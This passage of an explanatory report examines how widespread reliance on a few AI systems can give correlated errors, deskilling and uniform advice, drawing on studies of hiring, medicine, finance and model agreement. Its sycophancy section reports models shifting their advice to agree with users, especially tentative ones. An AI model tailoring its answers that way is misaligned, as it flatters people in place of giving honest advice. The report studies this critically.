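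The 19 doctors were all experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop. A likely explanation is that they had come to expect the AI to point out growths and searched less carefully when it was off. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random to the two periods, so patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from earlier ones. For example, doctors may have tended to use the AI for patients they considered more likely to have growths. The decline remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for differences the researchers recorded.

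Three months is also too short to tell whether the loss would continue, level off or disappear once doctors noticed it. And the study did not follow trainees, the group American doctors say they are most worried about. Experienced doctors who become less attentive may recover the habit with practice, but trainees who have always had the AI may never develop it and would then need a different remedy, such as regular sessions with the system switched off.

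Patients are not necessarily worse off when doctors lose unaided skill. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that uses AI in every examination might find more growths than before, even if its doctors have become less skilled at finding them unaided. The loss of skill would matter most when the system is unavailable or fails to highlight a growth, because doctors must then rely on their own detection.

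## Why many people relying on the same system can do worse as a group

People often miss errors in AI answers, but it can still be reasonable for each person not to check, because checking takes time or money and usually only confirms the answer. If everyone in a group skips checking and relies on systems that make the same mistakes, however, the group may do badly.

### What a check is worth

Checking an answer pays when

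error rate × loss from an error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose a saver asks a chatbot whether to move his pension. The chatbot gets such questions wrong 2% of the time, a wrong answer would cost him £5,000, and a check would catch 60% of errors. The check is worth an average of 0.02 × £5,000 × 0.6 = £60. He should probably do it if it takes half an hour on a free guidance website, but if he has to pay an adviser £200, he loses money on average by checking.

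If a newer model gets only 0.5% of such questions wrong, the same check is worth £15, so better AI gives people a good reason to check less. The value also falls to £15 if the saver checks with a second chatbot that shares most of the first one's errors and so catches 15% of them instead of 60%. Few people know these numbers for their own questions, so they have to guess what a check is worth.

This calculation covers only the saver's own loss. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question. If each has an independent 2% chance of getting a wrong answer, about 200 of them will get one, and almost never more than 250. If they all receive the same answer, there is a 98% chance that nobody gets a wrong one and a 2% chance that everybody does. Each person's risk and the average of 200 wrong answers are the same in both cases. But if the shared wrong answer is to sell a particular fund, 10,000 people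 selling it in the same week can push down its price for holders who never asked a chatbot.

A shared error is at least easier to notice, and the provider can correct it for everyone at once. A saver who finds and reports one may therefore save other people far more than £60 in total. He gains only £60 himself, so he has less reason to check than would be best for the group.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

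A group's average judgement is often better than most of its members' judgements, because one person guesses too high and another too low. This works less well when people make the same mistakes. If n people each make a judgement, the variance of the error in their average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Here s² is the variance of each person's error, which measures how far off they typically are, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together. The formula comes from adding n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by n². It assumes that everyone has the same s², every pair has the same r, and there is no shared bias, so each person's errors average to zero over many questions.

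As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change. Adding people can therefore cancel only the part of the error that they do not share.

Suppose 100 people judge for themselves, each with error variance s² = 1, and their errors have correlation r = 0.2. The error variance of their average is 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208. If they all adopt AI answers, which halves each person's error variance to 0.5 but raises the correlation to 0.77, the error variance of their average rises to 0.5 × (0.77 + 0.23/100) = 0.386. The group's average is less accurate even though each person is more accurate. The 100 unaided people are equivalent to about five fully independent judges of the same individual quality, and the 100 AI users are equivalent to about 1.3.

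The variances are invented, but the correlations are based on *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro measured a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three LLMs and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Applying 0.77 to people assumes they copy the models' answers.

The result reverses if the AI is accurate enough. With r still at 0.77, the AI users' average is better than the unaided average once s² falls below about 0.27, roughly a quarter of the unaided figure. The result also depends on group size. With s² at 0.5, groups of two or three do better with AI, while groups of four or more do worse. Shared errors should therefore be a greater concern in a market with thousands of traders than with a pair of examiners.

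The effect on the group also depends on whether people copy the AI's answer or only move towards it. Suppose all 100 people receive the same AI answer, with an error variance of 0.5, and each moves 45% of the way towards it, as people did on average in Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment. If the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, the error variance of the group's average falls to about 0.164, from 0.208 without AI. If everyone copies the answer outright, it rises to 0.5. With these numbers, the AI makes the group's average more accurate as long as people give its answer less than about 59% of the weight. The gain would be smaller if the AI tended to make the same mistakes as people, which is plausible for systems that learn from human writing.

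Assuming no shared bias probably makes AI look better than it is. A shared bias adds its square to the squared error of the group's average, and adding more people doesn't remove it. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The size of r is also open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that apparent excess agreement between models can almost vanish once the analyst allows for some questions being harder than others.

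### Two firms and one algorithm

Members of a group may fail to avoid shared errors even when those errors can make the group worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show why with a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate on its own.

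A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks that candidate too low for either firm using the list to reach. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

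| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 56% |
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 36% | 42% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms choose it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 42% if both had kept their recruiters. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has no chance of getting that candidate, because either its rival has already hired them or the ranking failed to identify them. A separate recruiter might have spotted someone the first firm missed.

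In this example, both firms end up worse off only if the algorithm is right 75% to 84% of the time. Below 75%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its own recruiter. Above 84%, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general result. However accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves both worse off, provided two conditions hold:

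- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A firm hiring second then gains from having a fresh opinion.
- A firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker rival leaves better candidates behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. A firm using a recruiter would do better if its rival also used one, because the rival would then be a weaker competitor. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a reason to choose it, but both would still do better using recruiters.

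The conditions do not always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference once its accuracy is accounted for. In another example, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate independent one.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are also small. In an example with two firms and three candidates, the shared algorithm reduces the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. But they show that far larger losses are possible, including cases where firms that would have gained from hiring lose money instead.

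*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) sets a limit on such losses for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided no candidate has a negative value. If every ranking is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as the wrong one, the best possible total value is at most twice what firms achieve by choosing for themselves. This allows a loss of nearly half, and the paper constructs a case that comes close, though it presents the limit as reassuring. If the rankings are biased, and a ranking can be twice as likely to put a pair in the wrong order as the right one, the limit rises from twice to five times.

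The hiring result does not carry over directly to every profession. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies it to legal decisions such as risk assessment and sentencing. But two courts that use the same sentencing tool do not compete for the same defendant, so a good decision in one does not leave the other with a worse choice. Shared errors may still harm courts in other ways, such as when an appeal repeats the original mistake.

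### When every door closes on the same person

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure losses to the firms, but a shared algorithm can also harm the people it ranks. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) define outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people receive a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. For example, every employer might turn down the same job applicant because they all screen CVs in a similar way.

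One measure of the effect of sharing a system divides the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would if the decisions were unrelated. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.1% of sound borrowers will be refused by all three. If the banks use the same model, all three will refuse the same 10%, and the measure is 100. Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an auditor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference.

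Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components cause this effect. When they trained models for different tasks on the same data instead of separate samples from the same source, the models were generally more likely to fail the same people, although their accuracy was nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness test that only compares groups could miss it.

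The results for shared models were mixed. In tests on photos of faces, models built on a common foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) failed together less often than models trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's wider training data may have kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of one small dataset. If so, relying on a common system can sometimes make errors less alike.

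Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with real CVs and LLMs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one fixed ranking, 75% would get none, so using different models left far fewer applicants without an interview. The 20% is not entirely a sign of error, because 20 careful recruiters would also agree that some applicants did not suit the job.

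### Who gains when everyone uses the same ranking

A shared algorithm does not necessarily leave more people without a job. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that if the number of openings is fixed, the number of applicants who miss out is fixed too. Kim and colleagues' firms could all interview the same people, but 20 firms with one vacancy each would still have to hire 20 different people to fill their vacancies.

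Using a shared hiring algorithm changes who gets the jobs. When many firms judge applicants separately, a strong applicant has many chances to impress one of them. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the firms together hire almost exclusively the strongest applicants, even though each firm's judgement is unreliable and they share no information. With a shared algorithm, a strong applicant who gets an unluckily low score gets that score at every firm, and a weaker applicant with a lucky score takes the job, so employers do worse.

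In the model, applicants do better on average under a shared algorithm, because anyone who scores well enough to get a job receives offers from every firm and so gets their first choice. Submitting more applications also brings less advantage, which helps people who cannot submit many. The main losers are strong applicants, who would almost certainly have found a job somewhere if firms had judged them separately.

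These results depend on the kind of mistakes firms make. If firms' scores are occasionally wildly wrong, an applicant's best score is a poor guide to their ability, and separate judgements become no better than picking at random. The model also leaves out bias against particular groups. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) likewise finds that more similar rankings produce better matches for applicants overall, but that inequality can rise if the rankings are more similar for one group than for another.

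*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes the fullest case that critics exaggerate the danger. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the two firms. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a fair comparison of algorithms with people should not treat human judgements as independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so an applicant may meet the same prejudice at many firms even without an algorithm.

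Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can preserve variety by combining many separate judgements into one ranking. In their hiring simulations, this approach did best, followed closely by separate algorithms, with an ordinary shared algorithm further behind. But they acknowledge that using an algorithm saves a company little if it still has to collect an opinion from every recruiter first.

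The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive is that relying on the same system can keep a group from learning. Suppose the better of two treatments happens not to work for the first few patients. If every doctor follows the same running tally of results, they will all abandon it and never discover the mistake. If groups of doctors keep separate tallies, some are more likely to persist and find out that it works. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for choices between two options, where everyone picks whichever has done best so far. They add that a little experimentation, or a few people who ignore the recommendation, can be enough to avoid the problem.

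Their defence is weaker outside hiring, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The argument from a fixed number of places clearly fails in much of medicine and law. A missed diagnosis in one patient does not produce a correct one in another, and a tenant wrongly losing a case does not let someone else win. The argument also fails for exam marks unless examiners award a fixed number of each grade.

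### Which decisions are pooled

The variance formula applies only where someone combines several judgements. Health, law, finance and education each involve some decisions like this and some that one person makes alone.

| Field | Pooled | Not pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Second opinions; two radiologists reading one scan | Whether to see a doctor about a cough |
| Law | Appeals; panels of several judges | Whether to settle a dispute |
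| Finance | Market prices | How one household divides its savings |
| Education | Double marking | Which course to take; a mark from one teacher |

When 10,000 people with coughs ask an AI what to do, whether each of them comes to harm depends on the answer that person received, not on the average of their decisions. A more accurate system is better for each of them even if its errors are shared. Many of the decisions people use AI for are like this, so the formula is no reason to discourage that use. Shared errors can still matter if people's actions affect one another, as when thousands of savers sell the same fund.

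#### Second opinions and appeals

A second opinion or an appeal fails to correct an error when both judgements are wrong. If each is wrong with probability q and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability q² + r × q(1 − q). Two doctors who are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, are both wrong in 2.8% of cases. Two AI systems that are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.77, are both wrong in 3.9%. A patient who can always resolve a disagreement correctly therefore does better with the two doctors, even though each doctor is less accurate than each AI system.

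Agreement between AI systems can also give false reassurance. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows that a majority becomes more reliable as a panel grows, provided its members are independent and right more often than not. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) analyses panels that answer yes-or-no questions. By its formula, three independent advisers that are each right 80% of the time are right about 98% of the time when they all agree. If the three are in effect one system, the figure stays at 80%, even though the user still sees three matching answers.

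People seem to take such agreement as a reason to trust AI. In an experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants relied more on a panel of three AI advisers when its members agreed.

Some disagreement is normal even on a very good panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. If a panel disagrees much less than its members' accuracy would predict, the questions may be easy, or the members may be making the same mistakes.

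#### Double marking and market prices

Double marking reduces error partly by averaging two marks. On the earlier figures, two examiners who both adopt AI marks would produce a more accurate average than two who mark unaided (an error variance of 0.44 against 0.60). But schools and universities also use disagreements between the two examiners to find scripts that need a third. If both adopt the same wrong mark, nobody sends the script to a third examiner.

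A market price pools many people's judgements, so it is more exposed to errors they share. When a household divides its savings among investments, its own return is not an average, but its purchases help set prices. If most investors make the same mistake, though, anyone with independent information can profit by betting against them, which helps correct the price.

When many people make the same choice, whether the crowding corrects itself may depend on how the market works. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which LLM agents choose carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The agents' choices are extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether they remain concentrated depends on the market's institutions rather than on which models the agents use. A shortage of space or a higher price can push some customers elsewhere,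 but no price rises when too many people follow a chatbot's advice about a cough.

### Training systems to make different mistakes

One remedy for shared errors is to build models that are equally accurate but fail on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how far this is possible when all the models must learn from a single dataset. They aim to reduce the chance that every model is wrong about the same person.

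Whether several models fail together depends on where their errors come from. Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting values, and some errors come from these choices. A model retrained with new random choices may avoid them. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works well for "replicable" methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples of data if the random choices stay the same. Because changing the data makes little difference to these methods, their errors must come mostly from the random choices, which are easy to change. As more models are trained with new random choices, the chance that they all fail together shrinks exponentially, down to a limit set by how replicable the method is.

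Retraining a model on the same data can't supply information the data lack. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small group of qualified applicants who are missing from the training data. Every model trained on that data may then reject them. If the dataset is just large enough to contain one member of the group on average, there is about a 37% chance that it contains none. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data.

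Cohen and colleagues' results are mathematical, apply to systems that sort cases into two categories, and have not been tested on LLMs in their paper. A company that applied the idea to a chatbot would have to give different users different answers to the same question. That might protect the group from a shared error, but two patients with the same symptoms could reasonably ask why they received different advice.

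## How similar the answers of different AI systems are

Shared errors can leave a group worse off, but its members share errors only if they use the same AI system or different systems that make the same mistakes. Most chatbot use goes to a few companies. It is harder to establish whether their models give similar answers, because that depends on the kind of question and on how much agreement a researcher would expect anyway.

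### A few companies with most of the users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported 950 million monthly users for its Gemini app, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that the app had passed 1 billion.

These totals make the two companies look closer than they are. Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one, and many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. It also claimed that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, and four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Both claims about time can be true only if AI apps outside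 the top two have almost no use, so the time figures are rough at best.

OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use its medical AI search tool daily. This is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's survey from early 2026, in which 39% of doctors said they used any AI tool to summarise research and standards of care. Use may have grown since then, but the company also has an interest in reporting a high figure.

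Companies that make tools for lawyers, banks and schools can build them on OpenAI's or Google's models and sell them under their own names. Two opposing law firms could therefore buy competing products and consult the same model without knowing it. OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses, but that total doesn't show how many of them make legal, financial or educational tools, so the share of such tools that run on the same few models is unclear.

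### How often models give the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues, who ran the hiring simulation with real CVs, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

One study compared AI models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, and two wrong models gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% at random.

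Models from the same company shared wrong answers only slightly more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Using the same architecture, the basic design of the network, added about 8 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy had the largest effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. Checking a good chatbot's answer with another company's good chatbot may therefore be a less independent check than it seems. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

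The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the pairings themselves and treated any difference from their ratings as the model's error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of that correlation could come from the researchers' ratings, because if they undervalued a CV, every model that rated it fairly would appear to make the same mistake.

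In a simulated job market based on these ratings, the applicants whom the researchers rated highest had their lowest chance of finding a job when every firm used the same LLM. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. These models were more alike than models chosen at random, but in this simulation accuracy mattered more than variety.

Kim and colleagues also used accurate models to grade other models' answers. The grading models scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

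### How much agreement to expect from unrelated models

Jo and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Kim's study, question whether figures like these show that models agree too much. To make that claim, a researcher needs a null model, which is a calculation of how much two unrelated models would be expected to agree.

The simplest estimate of how often two AI systems would both be right or both be wrong by chance uses only their accuracy. If each is right on 80% of questions and their results are independent, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, for a total of 68%.

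But the simple null model treats every question as equally hard. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both AI models always get them right, and each has a 60% chance on each of the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time. They match on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% in total. That is 8 points more than the null model predicts, even though neither AI model's answers depend on the other's.

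Kim's measure avoids part of this problem by leaving out right answers, but its baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose that, of the models that get a four-option question wrong, three-quarters choose one wrong option and an eighth choose each of the other two. Two independent models that are both wrong will then give the same answer 59% of the time, almost the same as the 60% on Helm.

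Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from both leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method could also learn which wrong options were tempting. The chance that AI model j judges item i correctly rises with

aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ

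where θⱼ is the AI model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers subtracted these predicted chances from the actual results and checked whether the remainders were correlated between models.

An analysis that treated every item as equally difficult found strong correlations between models, much like those in earlier work. When difficulty was allowed to vary, the correlations were much smaller. For some pairs, a strongly positive correlation became slightly negative, meaning that the two models agreed a little less than expected. The correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured between forecasting models may also partly reflect differences in difficulty, since some events are harder to predict than others.

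#### Why similar models can look independent

The reanalysis doesn't prove that the models are independent, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If a teacher taught thirty pupils the wrong date for a battle and only those pupils sat the test, the question would look hard. The shared mistake would become visible if pupils from other schools also sat the test and got the date right.

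Excess agreement is hardest to detect when all the models in a study are alike. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 simple models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, a single type of model, and should make similar errors. Analysed alone, these forty showed almost no excess agreement. It appeared only as the researchers added models of other types. Similarly, OpenAI's models on Helm looked independent until the analysis included other companies' models.

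They also prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement. At the extreme, it can give every AI model its own chance of success on every question, set to match the observed results. A finding of no excess agreement may then mean only that the null model was too flexible.

Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models on Helm were independent or too alike for the method to work. The results on Hugging Face were clearer. The models there fell into two groups that matched their developer and model family, but not their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that some monoculture exists in that dataset.

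When two chatbots give someone the same wrong answer, the effect on that person is the same whatever the reason, but the reason affects what might help. If the mistake is easy for anybody to make, people without AI may make it too, and a wider choice of models would do little good. If only models trained in similar ways tend to make it, a differently trained model or a person could catch it.

### Advice and other questions with no right answer

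Agreement between models can push many people in the same direction even when a question has no right answer and the agreement is therefore not a shared error. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* with 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Ten people chose the action they preferred in each dilemma, and 25 models gave advice on it.

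On dilemmas that divided people about evenly, a model asked twenty times gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. When ten models from different families were asked, an average of more than 83% of them recommended whichever action was more popular among the ten. If each model had chosen at random, that average would be about 62%.

The researchers told the models to choose one action. A chatbot allowed to present both sides would presumably steer people less, so the result applies best to users who insist on a clear recommendation. Ten people is also a small sample, and some dilemmas that split them five to five would split a larger group less evenly.

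Legal standards that depend on judgement show a similar pattern. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a home. They put the same questions to about 250 people. The models' answers usually varied less than people's. On the landlord question, most models answered 24 hours.

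The typical model answer could also be far from the typical human one. The median person thought that an employer could reasonably stop a former employee from working for competitors for 6 months, while the median model answer was 12 months. When asked how long the government can detain an immigrant before removal, people gave a median answer of 10 days and models gave 90, although the models disagreed with one another more than people did on that question. Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without reasoning, which probably encouraged stock answers.

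Different models also tend to reply in a similar tone. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compares replies to 1,280 personal situations posted on Reddit. An AI judge classed 91% to 99.8% of the replies from three leading models as mainly reassuring, compared with 46% of the human replies that Reddit communities had selected. Two reassuring replies can still recommend different actions, so this finding is weaker evidence of uniform advice than the results on the dilemmas.

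#### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim that AI models give similar answers to open-ended questions comes from a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who called the effect an "Artificial Hivemind". They measured how close two responses were in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical, and used 0.8 as the threshold for convergence. Responses to unrelated prompts score only about 0.11, so 0.8 looks very high by comparison.

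Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this comparison too easy to exceed. Two responses to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 for similarity even when their ideas differ, such as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. In Jiang's data, about 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times that share, so some convergence remains.

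Jiang and colleagues did not measure how varied people's answers would be. In their own test, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models involved a river, but people have used that metaphor since Heraclitus. The researchers collected a few human responses for comparison but left them out because they suspected that most had come from LLMs.

#### Whether models are becoming more alike

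Evidence on whether AI systems' answers are becoming more similar is mixed. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences models and readers picked out of texts. On its measure, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, compared with about 0.04 between two readers. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, was 0.203.

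*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared full responses to 279 open-ended prompts. Among 15 models released between 2024 and 2026, the overall meaning of responses moved 10% closer together, but their sentence-by-sentence content moved 9.6% further apart. The sentence measure better matched people's judgements of whether two responses meant the same thing. The study covered models that anyone can download, not the most popular chatbots, which may have changed differently.

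### What a fair measurement would need

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers choose varied models and questions, and decide on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement to treat as expected. They then recommend repeating the analysis with several reasonable null models and investigating why any results differ. This approach works best for questions with right answers. Jo and colleagues do not settle which null model would suit free text.

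For advice, a comparison with people seems more useful, because people who don't ask a chatbot would often ask a friend or a professional instead. A good study would give people and models the same problems in the same words, and make sure the people did not use AI. It would compare the actions both groups recommend as well as their wording.

A measure of how similar AI answers are should also account for how many people use each model. Twenty models whose answers differ from ChatGPT's add little variety if hardly anyone uses them. If one system had 60% of users and two others had 20% each, two users chosen at random would have a 44% chance of having asked the same one. Any similarity between the systems would further increase the overlap in answers.

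### Why models converge

Companies train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, use similar architectures and start with the same task, predicting the next piece of text. Patel and colleagues list these as likely causes of similarity, but their study does not test them. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models answered a survey, and those from the same company agreed only slightly more than those from different companies. This is some evidence that using a different company's model makes little difference, as would be expected if shared industry practices matter most.

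The evidence about preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards responses that raters like, is more direct. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) cites research showing that raters prefer familiar, typical responses, so models trained separately may all move towards the typical one. Qiu and colleagues followed two training programmes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, stage by stage. The average distance in meaning between the two models' responses fell from 0.252 after they had learned from example answers to 0.172 after preference training, although some differences in layout and opening phrases grew. Both programmes come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar preference data could explain some of the convergence.

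Different products can also share components, or even the whole model. Copies of one model add very little variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated prediction market in which ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Web search may be another shared component. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that when four models could search the web for investment advice, they spread clients' money more widely, but three also gave different clients more similar portfolios. This may be because searches for different clients lead to the same pages.

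### Why two users may still get different advice

Most of these studies gave every model the same prompt, but users phrase their questions differently, and answers also vary with the language of the prompt. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries when asked in English to pick a word. The usual choice was "sun" in Russian and Spanish, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. Two Polish speakers might therefore well get the same default answer, but it would differ from an English speaker's.

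Asking for originality also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the metaphors they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

#### Two savers, one model

Personal details can change advice far more. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used the profiles of 100 real US households to test how savers' willingness to take financial risks affects the share of their money that AI models recommend investing in stocks. The comparison kept age, income and wealth the same. For savers who rated their willingness at 10 out of 10, the seven models in the study recommended 48 to 72 percentage points more in stocks than for those who rated it at 0. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1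 Sol recommended no stocks for any household.

AI financial advice may vary more from client to client than human advice does. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which an LLM responded about three times as strongly as human advisers to a client's stated risk tolerance. They also cite research showing that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

But some of the variety is noise. A US survey asked the same people about risk twice, two years apart, and 41% changed their answer. When Bakshi and colleagues changed only that answer in these people's profiles, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Two savers may therefore get different advice partly because of their mood when they answered the question.

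Warning the models that a client's answer was unreliable made some models' advice steadier but also more generic. With the warning, the models recommended 22% in shares, instead of 4%, for clients unwilling to take any risk. Asking a single clarifying question worked better in a scripted test, cutting the average change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer.

Even when advice is personalised, savers who give the same rating may get similar advice from rival companies, because all seven models relied heavily on that rating.

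#### Advice that follows the user's view

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's view, can also lead AI systems to give users different advice. If two partners disagree about buying a house and each ask a sycophantic model, it could agree with both. *Low-Cost Assays* describes a test of 45 models on 20 choices between two defensible options, such as renting or buying a home. The researchers asked about each option neutrally, then as a statement ending in "right?". The ending made some models up to 32 percentage points more likely to agree and others up to 32 points less likely. Newer models tended to resist users who sounded confident, but nearly all models agreed with users who sounded tentative.

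Longer conversations give a model more chances to pick up the user's view. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment on charitable donations, an LLM became more like the people it advised by accommodating their perspective. According to the paper, the attitudes a model expresses in isolation may not carry over to real conversations. Single-prompt tests, including most of those on dilemmas and legal standards, may therefore overstate how uniform advice is in practice.

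Sycophancy preserves differences between users by repeating their own views back to them, so it does not protect them from their mistakes. It also adds no variety to the answers given to people who have not yet formed a view. If the man with the cough has no opinion about whether to fly when he asks, he will probably get the model's default answer.

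## Whether people who use AI come to decide alike

Similar answers from AI systems would matter little if their users still decided as differently as before. The fourth link in the argument therefore depends on evidence that people who use AI make more similar judgements than people who don't.

More similar judgements can be an improvement. Two pathologists who used to disagree about a biopsy may both recognise the cancer once they use the same AI tool, or they may both miss it. If several treatments are reasonable, two doctors may recommend the same one, so that neither is wrong but patients hear of fewer options. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a study that reports only how often people agree.

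### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

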